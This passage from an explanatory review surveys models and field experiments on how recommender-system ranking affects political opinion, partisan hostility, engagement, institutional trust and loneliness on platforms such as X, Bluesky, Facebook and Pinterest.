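*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives a simple model of the drift. An opinion is a number x from 0 to 1, and after each item it becomes (1 − α)x + αr, where r is the item's position and α is the strength of its influence. The feed shows items at position 1 to anyone above 0.5 and items at position 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.1, a user who starts at 0.51 reaches 0.94 after 20 items, while one who starts at 0.49 falls to 0.06. This happens even though the feed chooses each item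 using only the user's current opinion, without predicting how it will change. Showing people varied items some of the time keeps them away from the extremes but reduces engagement. The model assumes that people engage only with what they agree with, though De Pasquale and colleagues concede that people also engage with things that enrage them.

More realistic models give more mixed results. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulated a TikTok-style feed where users can like, dislike or ignore an item and choose how long to watch it. A population that began neutral tended to polarise, but one that was already polarised did not polarise further. Adding viral content, which the feed showed to users regardless of their views, reduced polarisation.

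Users can also defend themselves, in theory. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less whenever their opinions have strayed too far from where they began. If the feed and their friends keep pulling their opinions hard enough, these users eventually stop clicking. The feed then no longer influences them directly, but it can still reach them through friends who keep clicking. This defence requires people to notice that they are changing, and critics of hidden influence think they can't.

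Some engineers now treat the choice of objective as a stability problem. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, designed a recommender that is rewarded for matching users' opinions and penalised for polarising them or moving them from where they would have settled without it. The penalty is similar to Carroll and colleagues', but extended to a network of friends. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) finds that if these rewards and penalties are weighted wrongly, the best-scoring policy may not keep opinions stable, or there may be no best policy.

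Experiments on real people offer little support for a strong push in either direction. In a 2020 experiment, Facebook showed users a smaller share of like-minded content and more from the other side for three months, and their attitudes didn't measurably change. People may change more slowly than the simulated users, or on matters less entrenched than party politics. Either way, 20 or 30 items are far too few to turn a real person into a partisan, and a system has much less to gain from an effort that takes years and usually fails.

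### What real platforms train for

Many deployed feeds also optimize only for the next reaction. De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as "largely experimental" and not yet in wide use. Engineers have practical reasons to avoid it, since it needs enormous amounts of data and has to choose among a vast number of items. *RecoMind* (2025), which offers a way to convert existing systems to it, calls the conversion costly and risky. But Carroll and colleagues cite such work led by YouTube, Meta and others that brought significant gains in real use, and Kasirzadeh and Evans say Facebook had begun to build reinforcement learning into its systems.

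The distinction is also becoming less useful, because companies have found ways to reward long-term engagement without full reinforcement learning. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins. Return visits are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so the engineers looked for behaviour within a session that predicts them. One of the best predictors was how far someone follows a chain of related Pins, which the engineers call a "rabbit hole".

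A Pin now gets credit for what the user saves, downloads or screenshots later in the session, with later actions counting for less. It loses credit if people open it and leave within a second. Pinterest uses these rewards in its home feed, related Pins, search and notifications. This is close to what a simple reinforcement learner does, because the system chooses items by the engagement that tends to follow them and then retrains on the results. However, the rewards cover only a short period, and people mostly use Pinterest for things like recipes and furniture.

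Other companies judge their systems by similar measures. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has over 400 million daily users who spend more than two hours a day on it. *SWIM* (2026) reports that in a week-long test on the app, a new way to choose among lists of videos raised time spent by 0.351%, or about 25 seconds per person per day, and seven-day retention by 0.048%. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that a two-month Pinterest test in 2025, with around 12 million users in each group, raised how often people returned to their saved Pins by roughly 1%. These tests didn't measure opinions, so they can't show whether anyone's views changed.

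Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign to reduce late-night use of a large short-video app. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app boosted short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed, but only for randomly chosen users. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

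Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. The reminders gave it evidence that these people liked such videos, and it kept showing them after the reminders stopped. So a real system learned from people's reactions to keep them up later, against the company's stated aim.

Luo and colleagues describe this as discovering a taste that people already had rather than creating one. The two are hard to tell apart from platform records, because clicks go up in both cases. To separate them, a platform would have to ask people directly about their tastes and opinions before and after it changed the feed.

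## Whether changing a feed's ranking changes political hostility

Between 2023 and early 2025, researchers ran four field experiments that changed what people saw on X, Facebook, Reddit or Bluesky and surveyed them about politics before and after. Unlike the 2020 studies with Meta, none depended on a platform's cooperation. Two found that re-ranking a feed can slightly reduce hostility between parties. A third, which compared X's own algorithm with a chronological feed, found a change in people's policy views but none in their hostility.

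### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between "For you", which its algorithm ranked, and "Following", which was chronological. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the study and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of both turning the algorithm off and turning it on.

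Turning the algorithm on moved people's political views to the right. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, those who switched were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched also took a less favourable view of Ukraine's president and gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. Republicans and independents seemed to account for the change, but the sample was too small to be sure.

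Turning the algorithm off had no measurable effect on any of these views. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, because this group was three times as large as the other.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had a somewhat larger share of conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%), more posts by political activists on both sides, and less than half as many posts from news outlets. People who turned the algorithm on began to follow some of the conservative activists they saw.

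Turning off a feed's algorithm doesn't undo the follows it led to. Suppose a woman who has always used the chronological feed tries "For you", likes what an activist says and follows him. If she then goes back to "Following", his posts will still appear, because that feed shows everyone she follows. Someone who has used "For you" for years has already followed many accounts this way.

The researchers partly checked this by looking at each person's chronological feed after the experiment, even if that person wasn't using it. The chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had kept it off. This figure is rough because it relies on the few hundred people who ran the researchers' browser extension.

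Another explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users. They may, for instance, care more about controlling what they read and react more strongly when an algorithm takes over. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

Turning the algorithm on or off had almost no effect on hostility between the parties. On a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation, the estimated effect was −0.004 standard deviations for turning it on and 0.002 for turning it off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are more rigid than opinions about current events. The "For you" feed showed people more posts from activists, but it also showed them more from entertainment accounts (52% of posts, compared with 42% in the chronological feed), which probably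 don't make people angrier at the other party.

These results come from X in the summer of 2023, under an owner with strong political views, and the company can change its algorithm at any time.

### Outrage on Bluesky

X's ranking combines many factors, so that experiment can't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can fully control the ranking. Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans for an eight-week study around the 2024 presidential election, and 1,475 completed it. One group had a feed ranked by predicted engagement, and another had a chronological feed. The third had a "diversified extremity" feed, which also used predicted engagement but ranked political posts lower if they were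 toxic or came from people who posted more than five times a day, and ranked constructive ones higher.

According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Posts from strangers were a large part of the problem. At the peak, 15.8% of them were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from within people's own networks.

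People on the engagement-based feed also came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party, especially after the election. This finding fits the theory that people learn what is normal from a distorted sample of posts, but the other results on norms don't fit it well.

Compared with people on the chronological feed, people on the engagement-based feed thought other users found toxic political posts less acceptable, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, which is that people who see a lot of abuse will conclude that others find it acceptable. Northwestern University describes the result as a loss of accuracy in a direction the researchers hadn't anticipated. Before the election, people on the engagement-based feed also guessed that toxic political posts were rarer, by about 4 percentage points, although they were seeing more of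 them. Both groups overestimated how common such posts were by around 30 points, so the engagement-based feed made this error slightly smaller. Perhaps people who see more abuse also see more replies objecting to it, but that is a guess.

The engagement-based feed didn't significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. In the earlier studies on a simulated site, people were more inclined to write angry posts if they overestimated how normal such posts were. The Bluesky experiment provides no evidence that this misperception leads people to post more angrily, at least over eight weeks.

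Brady's experiment is also a weak test of whether engagement ranking makes people more hostile, though the evidence about what the ranking showed people is much stronger. A referee pointed out that the original plan, with 1,600 participants, could reliably detect effects on attitudes only if they were at least about 0.10 standard deviations. An earlier study with more than ten times as many people had found effects of 0.03 to 0.06. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the platform was growing extremely fast at the time.

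The third feed reduced toxic posts, as intended. Its formula also rewarded constructive posts, but the feed contained slightly fewer of them than the engagement-based feed, apparently for two reasons. The formula penalised the most prolific posters, some of whom also wrote many of the constructive posts. And the software that labelled posts as constructive often gave that label to reasoned arguments that ended in a burst of outrage, which the engagement-based feed promoted.

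### Moving hostile posts up or down

To test whether hostile posts make their readers more hostile, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. (*Science* published the final version in 2025.)

Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared on screen. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. By this standard, about a tenth of the posts participants normally saw were hostile.

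After three days with no changes, the researchers altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment with 727 people, they pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of half the participants, who saw 91% fewer of them than the other half. In the other, with 529 people, they inserted about 11 hostile posts a day from each participant's own side into half the feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than the comparison group. People who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The two separate experiments found effects in opposite directions, as expected, which is reassuring. But the margins of error are wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first effect and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the second. That may be why a 23% increase in hostile posts seemed to matter as much as a 91% reduction.

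The changes also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, by around 4 or 5 points on a 100-point scale. In the survey after the experiment, the researchers found no such difference in emotions, but feelings about the other party still differed. Nobody measured whether those feelings still differed a month later.

About three-quarters of the participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X. This makes it less likely that participants guessed the experiment's purpose and gave the answers the researchers hoped for. It also suggests that a platform could make its users feel warmer or colder towards a political party without most of them noticing.

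The participants were all partisans who already saw a fair amount of politics on X, so the effect on a typical user is probably smaller. They also had to use X in a browser. Martin Saveski, one of the researchers, told the journalist Simon Makin that a version for apps would be technically harder. More importantly, the experiment shows that hostile posts affect people, but it doesn't show that X's ranking makes people more hostile than another ranking would. The researchers changed the number of hostile posts directly, and most of the changes were much larger than a switch to a chronological feed would produce.

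### How bridging-based ranking works

Another approach, bridging-based ranking, promotes posts that people on opposing sides value. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions. One version rates each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, then does the same for an average Democrat. The post's bridging score is the lower of the two ratings.

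Here are three invented posts.

| Post | Republicans | Democrats | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about a Democratic senator | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| A nurse's account of a rural hospital closing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A notice of a committee meeting | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the feed ranked posts by average rating, the joke would come first, because Republicans' enthusiasm outweighs Democrats' dislike. The bridging score puts the nurse's account first because extra enthusiasm from one side can't make up for dislike on the other. The committee notice offends nobody but scores badly because it bores everyone. In Stray and colleagues' system, a post needed at least a 3 from both parties, so only the nurse's account would have qualified.

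X already uses the same basic idea in Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts. Notes need approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

A platform can't ask both parties about every post, so Stray and colleagues had a language model guess the ratings. They didn't systematically check its guesses. Even if the guesses were correct, the feed could leave out posts that people may need to read. For example, a party's supporters might give a 1 to an accurate report that their leader has lied, and the feed would then exclude it.

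Other versions rank posts by tone, favoring qualities such as compassion, curiosity and careful reasoning, on the theory that posts written this way are better at bridging divides. These versions don't need to predict how each party will react, but a compassionate post can still be one-sided.

### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking methods, picked three of the entries and added two of their own. They used a browser extension to apply the five rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Of the 9,386 Americans in the study, 2,729 kept the platforms' normal ranking and the rest each got one of the five.

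The index of affective polarisation combined feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. An asterisk marks results that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044* |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Moved posts up for a constructive tone and down for insults and outrage | −0.042* |
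| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts up for a constructive tone | −0.015 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that had a good bridging score | −0.011 |
| All five together | | −0.027* |

All five estimates are in the same direction, but they aren't independent, because the researchers compared every ranking with the same control group. If that group happened to be unusually polarised, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarisation. Polarisation was also one of ten main outcomes, and the combined result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing that many. Overall, this is decent evidence of a small effect, and it is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues' results are in a similar direction.

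Diverse Approval, the purest form of bridging-based ranking, had the smallest estimated effect, but the margins of error are too wide to conclude that it works less well than the others. Still, the evidence so far is better for showing people less outrage or more news than for showing them posts that both parties like. It isn't clear why adding news helped, since the people who got it knew no more about current events than the control group.

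The researchers found that the new rankings had no significant overall effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Social trust, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

About half of the fall in polarisation seems to have come from people cooling towards their own side rather than warming to their opponents, although neither change was significant by itself. By this measure, a person can become less polarised just by liking their own side less, which isn't what most people hope for from a less hostile feed.

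More than 17,000 people installed the study's extension, but only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. Dropout rates were similar in all the groups, which makes a serious bias less likely.

### A small effect or two and a half years

A change of 0.027 standard deviations sounds negligible. If the answers follow a bell curve, it would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Psychologists conventionally call an effect small when it is about seven times this size.

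Stray and colleagues also report the result in degrees. Participants rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other, and the new rankings narrowed that gap by 1.48 degrees. In the United States, the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so the rankings reversed about 2.5 years of growth (1.48 / 0.6).

Much of the contrast comes from how slowly the gap has grown. At 0.6 degrees a year, it takes a decade to add 6 degrees, and almost any measurable change will amount to a year or more. Piccardi and colleagues' 2.11 degrees becomes about three years by similar reasoning. (Stray and colleagues treat the two results as comparable, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.48 degrees refers to the gap between the two parties.)

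The number of years also depends on the measure. The gap in thermometer ratings had a standard deviation of 35 degrees, so a change of 1.48 degrees is 0.042 standard deviations. The full index, which includes the questions about friends, changed by 0.027 standard deviations. At the growth rate from the 2020 deactivation study, 0.021 standard deviations a year, the index change equals about 1.3 years of growth, roughly half the headline figure. The thermometer result wasn't quite statistically significant by itself. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 3 degrees, or five years' growth, to no change.

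Comparing a new ranking's effect with a long-term trend can also mislead, because the trend continues while the effect may stop growing. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect they measured had levelled off, since users take about three months to adjust to a change on a platform. A company that adopted such a ranking might therefore see a one-time gain of 1.5 degrees. If everything else carried on as before, the trend would cancel that gain in two and a half years.

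But a small average change can matter when it reaches a lot of people. Suppose everyone in a population of 100 million became less polarised by 0.027 standard deviations. If polarisation followed a bell curve, the share of people at least two standard deviations above the original average would fall from 2.28% to 2.13%, or about 140,000 fewer very hostile people. This assumes that the most hostile people would change as much as everyone else, which these experiments didn't show.

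A platform might achieve more than the researchers did. The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, publishers and politicians might also change what they posted, as European parties said they had done after Facebook's 2018 change. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to be helpful, which is plausible, but their experiment couldn't measure them.

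Other ways of reducing hostility, such as arranged conversations between opponents, produce larger changes, averaging 5.4 degrees in a review that Stray and colleagues cite. But most are one-off exercises that are hard to repeat for millions of people, and their effects may fade. A ranking change reaches every user and can stay in place indefinitely, so even a 1.5-degree change could be worthwhile if it cost little.

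### The cost in engagement

In Stray and colleagues' experiment, whether a less hostile feed was also less engaging depended on the platform. The new rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day (roughly 7%) and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes (roughly 11%), but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes (roughly 11%).

The increase in time spent on X is surprising, because an outsider with a browser extension should not have been able to improve on X's ranking if it was already the best possible one for keeping people on the site. X could apparently have made its feed less hostile and kept users on the site longer, at least on computers. The exception was Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X by half a minute a day.

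A 7% loss is very large for a company like Facebook. Engineers at the video app Kuaishou reported a gain of 0.351% as a success. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes on X, but their study was too small to rule out a change that would matter a great deal to a company.

Time spent is also a poor measure of whether people like a feed. Overall, Stray and colleagues' participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that covered topics such as meaningful connections and upsetting posts. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings accounted for most of this difference. Both added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, and news can be depressing. The ranking with the largest estimated effect on polarisation also made people's experience worse.

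Combining bridging with less toxicity looks like a better option than Add News. It reduced polarisation by almost as much, without a significant effect on people's experiences, and it increased time on X by nearly half a minute a day. On Bluesky, people with the diversified extremity feed enjoyed the platform more after the election than those with the engagement-based feed, according to Northwestern University.

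A chronological feed compares badly with these alternatives. It cut the time people spent on Facebook by about a fifth in the 2020 experiment, and engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who turned on X's algorithm in 2023. The chronological feed did not make people less hostile in either case.

### Reconciling the results with earlier experiments

The new results contradict the earlier null findings less than the headlines suggest. The 2020 deactivation study estimated that leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Stray and colleagues' estimate of 0.027 was just precise enough. The 2020 experiment that reduced like-minded posts could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but not one this small. All three results are consistent with a small real effect.

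The amount of politics in the feed probably explains some of the remaining difference. Political posts made up about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed in 2020, but 32% of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw on X. Removing nearly all the hostile posts from a feed with that much politics is a drastic change, and a more precise one than switching Facebook to a chronological feed, which changed several things at once.

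Gauthier and colleagues offer a third explanation, that by 2020 people were already following accounts Facebook's algorithm had suggested. This could explain why the chronological feed didn't change people's views on policy. They think it could also explain why leaving Facebook made people less polarised in 2018, since leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

But a lasting effect of early exposure can't explain the null results on hostility. When people turned on X's algorithm for the first time, their policy views changed but their feelings about the parties did not. If there were such an effect, it should have shown up then.

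That result is also hard to reconcile with the other new experiments. On Bluesky, engagement-based ranking showed people more outrage. On X, seeing hostile posts made people feel colder towards the other party within a week. Seven weeks of X's algorithm should therefore have made people more hostile, especially since the 2023 audit of Twitter found that its ranked tweets were more hostile than the newest ones.

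The effect may have been too small to detect. About 1,200 people in Gauthier and colleagues' study started on the chronological feed, and the margin of error for polarisation was roughly ±0.035 standard deviations, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as the one Stray and colleagues found. The extra entertainment in "For you" may also have made hostile posts a smaller share of the feed. Or people may get used to hostile posts, so that an effect visible after one week has largely gone after seven. Gauthier and colleagues sorted posts by politics and account type but not by hostility, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

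All four experiments took place in the United States, three of them around the 2024 election, and none involved TikTok or YouTube. Like the Meta studies, they changed only individual participants' feeds, so they can't show what would happen if a ranking changed for everyone.

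## Whether social media lowers trust and weakens relationships

The small changes in political hostility that researchers have measured are a poor guide to whether feeds make people less trusting or lonelier. Trust in institutions, trust in strangers and personal relationships each need their own evidence. Much of the evidence on all three comes from comparing heavy and light users of social media, which can't establish that social media caused any differences between them.

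### Trust in institutions

Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, reviewed 496 articles on digital media and politics and classified the reported links as good or bad for democracy. People who used digital media more tended to trust institutions less. They also took part in politics more, from sharing a political message to protesting under an oppressive regime. The loss of political trust was more pronounced in established democracies, while the gains in participation often appeared in autocracies and emerging democracies.

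Only 24 of the articles, about one in twenty, provided the kind of causal evidence the reviewers examined. The reviewers recorded the direction of each link but not its size, so a tiny difference in trust counted as much as a large one. They also treated lower trust as bad for democracy, though some distrust is deserved.

*Diverging associations of traditional versus social media with government trust* (Borukhson, Fegert and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) gives a better idea of the size of the link. Every two weeks from May 2024 to February 2025, the researchers asked at least 1,500 people each in the United States and Germany how much they trusted the government and how often they got news from various sources. In total, 16,679 Americans and 11,277 Germans took part.

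The table shows how much more or less the heaviest users of social media for news trusted the government than the lightest users did. The trust scale runs from 0 (no trust at all) to 1 (a lot of trust).

| Use of traditional news media | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a month or less | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| In between | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| At least once a day | +0.05 | −0.05 |

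These differences are very small. One step between answers to the trust question, such as from "no trust at all" to "little trust", is 0.25, so the largest difference is a fifth of a step. By comparison, among the oldest Americans, Democrats were about a whole step more trusting than Republicans, during a period when the president was almost always a Democrat. Americans who followed traditional news every day trusted the government slightly more if they also used social media heavily.

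The link also appeared mostly among older people. After the researchers adjusted for traditional news use, income and party, heavier social media use was associated with lower trust only above about age 55 in the United States and 40 in Germany. This fits poorly with the idea that feeds are turning young people against government, since young people use them most.

### Whether distrust comes first

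People who distrust the government may look for news outside the established media, so distrust could lead to social media use rather than the other way round. To see which came first, Borukhson and colleagues followed the 1,649 Germans and 419 Americans who had answered the survey three times, at intervals of four to six weeks.

The study used a statistical model that compares each person with their own usual level. Someone who has always been cynical and always used Facebook heavily therefore provides no evidence about whether one affects the other. The researchers tested whether people who trust the government less than usual in one survey then use social media more than usual in the next, or whether heavier use comes before lower trust.

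In Germany, social media use predicted lower trust later, and low trust predicted more social media use later. The second link was stronger. Both links weakened as the time between surveys grew, and neither was statistically significant at three months or more. In the United States, the researchers found almost no link in either direction. They consider that result fairly reliable, but the US sample was a quarter the size of the German one and had an average age of 60, so they could have missed a modest effect.

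An earlier preprint of *Diverging associations of traditional versus social media with government trust* reported the opposite order for Germany. Its abstract described a self-reinforcing loop in which "social media use precedes declining trust", whereas the published version puts distrust first. Both versions report the same 20 surveys and the same number of participants, so the conclusion reversed without any new respondents. The published version should replace the preprint, including in work that cited the preprint as evidence that social media erodes trust.

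The reversal is a good reason to be wary of this kind of evidence. When links run in both directions, the main conclusion depends on which link appears stronger, and that can change with the analysis. One change can also come before another without causing it. Suppose a man loses his job in March, blames the government and immediately trusts it less. By April he is spending his afternoons on YouTube. The data would show his trust falling before his social media use rose, but losing his job caused both.

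Borukhson and colleagues accept that they can't rule out hidden causes like this. A single national event is a less likely explanation, because different participants answered the three surveys at different times over the eight months.

The same problem affects most of the articles that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed. If distrustful people tend to choose social media, studies will find that its users are less trusting, no matter how many countries researchers survey. The agreement among those studies is therefore weaker evidence that social media lowers trust than it appears to be.

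Some evidence comes closer to establishing cause. Sabatini and Sarracino studied Italy in *Online social networks and trust* (2019), taking account of outside influences on people's internet use. Borukhson and colleagues say the results point to a harmful effect of social media use on institutional trust. But when researchers removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months in 2020, those users' confidence in political institutions didn't detectably change. Both findings could be right, since the Italian study concerns whether people use social media at all and the Facebook experiment concerns one feature of a feed.

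### Trust in strangers

*World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that heavier social media use in Europe is associated with lower trust in strangers, neighbours, the police and the European Union. It adds that this pattern is stronger in regions with wider internet coverage and faster connections. But *Comparing the Effects of Traditional Media and Social Media Use* (Sun, Meng and Hu, 2023), a study of China during the pandemic, notes that earlier research had generally found that social media users trusted other people more.

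The *World Happiness Report* also has a chapter on trust and internet use, based on surveys of nearly 200,000 people in 30 European countries. Between 2016–19 and 2020–24, trust in other people and in institutions fell most among Generation Z (people born in 1997 or later) and Millennial women. Older people's trust was more stable. Over the same period, the time Generation Z in Western Europe spent online rose from about 4.6 to 5.6 hours a day.

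This is what critics of social media would expect. But the later surveys took place during and after the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted young people's education and social lives, so we can't tell from the timing whether social media or the pandemic is the explanation.

The chapter does include a causal estimate, but it is of how time online affects happiness and life satisfaction. It uses regional internet speed as what economists call an instrument. The idea is that when a region gets faster broadband, people there spend more time online for a reason unrelated to how happy they already were. If their happiness then falls relative to other regions, time online is a plausible cause. By this method, each extra hour online per day lowered a combined score for happiness and life satisfaction by about 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

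That is an estimate of the internet's effect on wellbeing. The calculation treats trust as another influence on wellbeing, not as a result of internet use, so it doesn't show that time online made anyone less trusting. It also covers everything people do online, from watching films to answering work emails. The estimate is valid only if faster broadband affects happiness solely through time online, which would not be the case if, for example, it also brought new employers to a region.

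Ranking experiments are a more direct test, and one by Stray and colleagues on Facebook, Reddit and X measured trust in strangers. Its five new rankings raised social trust by an average of 1.7 points out of 100. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones also raised trust when analyzed alone.

This is the most relevant result on feeds and social trust, but it is a weak basis for a conclusion because the study had many outcomes and the result on trust was significant only at the ordinary 5% level. The researchers had also mistakenly planned to combine the trust question with one about having friends in the other party. They reported the results both ways, and both were significant, so the mistake probably doesn't matter.

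If the effect is real, platforms could make people slightly more trusting by ranking posts differently. The experiment doesn't show that people trusted strangers more before they joined Facebook, because everyone in it was still using the platforms.

In a second, less encouraging experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, 2026) hid nearly all toxic posts and comments from some users of the same three platforms for six weeks. They then asked participants to guess how much of a bonus payment the people in an unrelated study had given to charity. This is a good way to measure someone's opinion of strangers because guessing high or low doesn't make the guesser look good or bad. Hiding toxic content barely changed the guesses, and it didn't much change participants' beliefs about how often people suffer discrimination.

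The two results may be compatible. Stray and colleagues' rankings also promoted or added posts, such as constructive ones, and showing people good behavior may raise trust more than hiding bad behavior does. Believing strangers are generous is also different from believing they are trustworthy. But the second experiment's main analysis included only 664 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the first experiment's.

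### Declines that began before social media

Americans were losing trust decades before social media feeds existed. Twenge, Campbell and Carter found that Americans' trust in each other and confidence in institutions fell between 1972 and 2012. Facebook was founded in 2004, so it can't have started either decline.

This is strong evidence that social media did not cause the whole loss of trust, but much weaker evidence that it did no harm, because a long decline can have different causes in different decades. To show that social media contributed, researchers would need to find that trust fell faster once people joined, and that it fell fastest among those who, for reasons unrelated to how trusting they already were, joined earliest or used it most.

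Recent trends are also too uneven to show a general collapse in trust. Trust in news has fallen slightly overall since 2015 in the countries researchers have tracked, but it has fluctuated, and in some countries it hasn't fallen at all. People who get their news on social media trust the news less than others do, but again, their distrust may have led them to social media.

### Loneliness and personal ties

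Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people became lonelier when toxic posts disappeared from their feeds, although one might expect hostile posts to drive people apart.

Their browser extension hid any post or comment if a program trained on human ratings predicted that at least a third of people would call it toxic. Toxic means rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a conversation. Toxic content made up 7.75% of what the comparison group saw and 0.05% of what the group with the filter saw. For half of the comparison group, the extension hid a similar amount of content at random, so the researchers could tell whether any effect came from seeing fewer toxic posts or fewer posts overall.

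After six weeks, the filter had made people lonelier by 0.34 standard deviations. It had also worsened their symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and raised the share with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect. People with the filter were no more likely than others to say that their experience of social media had changed.

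The researchers' explanation is that toxic posts often come from people who matter to the reader. A cousin's furious post about the local school is unpleasant, but her relatives learn from it what is worrying her and have something to talk about. If they no longer see the post, they lose that bit of contact with her.

Several details fit this account. The filter did more harm to people who saw a larger share of posts from acquaintances rather than pages and public figures. It had almost no effect on people who mainly used Reddit, which organises discussion by topic rather than around friends. Many of the hidden political posts also came from the reader's own side. On Facebook, 48% of toxic political posts favoured the reader's party and 11% the other party, with the rest unclear. People may have felt more alone in their opinions because they saw fewer people arguing for those opinions.

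The loneliness result is fragile, however. The researchers added the question partway through the project, so the estimate of 0.34 rests on 342 answers, two from each of about 171 people. When they included later answers from the first group of participants, the estimate fell to 0.21. The finding about acquaintances is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to have more friends in their feeds.

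It also fits poorly with other experiments. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing from their new rankings, one of which moved toxic posts down the feed. In earlier experiments, people who left Facebook felt slightly better. The difference may be that leaving spares people both the quarrels and the holiday photos that provoke envy, while the filter removed only the quarrels. Moving a post down the feed, unlike filtering it, also lets people who keep scrolling see it.

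Critics who say that feeds weaken relationships mean more than loneliness. The experiment didn't measure whether people saw their friends less or fell out with them. The best evidence on those questions comes from surveys, which have the usual difficulty of separating cause from correlation.

Young Europeans seem to be meeting up less. Helliwell and colleagues report answers on a seven-point scale, where 6 means meeting friends, relatives or colleagues several times a week and 5 means once a week. Generation Z's average in Western Europe fell from about 6.0 in 2016–19 to between 5.5 and 5.6 in 2020–24. The change was smaller in Central and Eastern Europe, where some older groups met slightly more often. Time online may have replaced time with friends, but the later period also includes the pandemic, which may explain some of the drop.

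What people do online seems to matter too. Among 15-year-olds in 47 countries, using the internet to communicate was associated with higher life satisfaction, while using social media or browsing for fun was associated with lower satisfaction. In Latin America, people who used platforms built for keeping in touch tended to be happier, while heavy users of platforms with algorithmic feeds tended to be less happy. These findings are consistent with the argument that scrolling is a poor substitute for talking to friends, but teenagers with nobody to message may also scroll because they are lonely.

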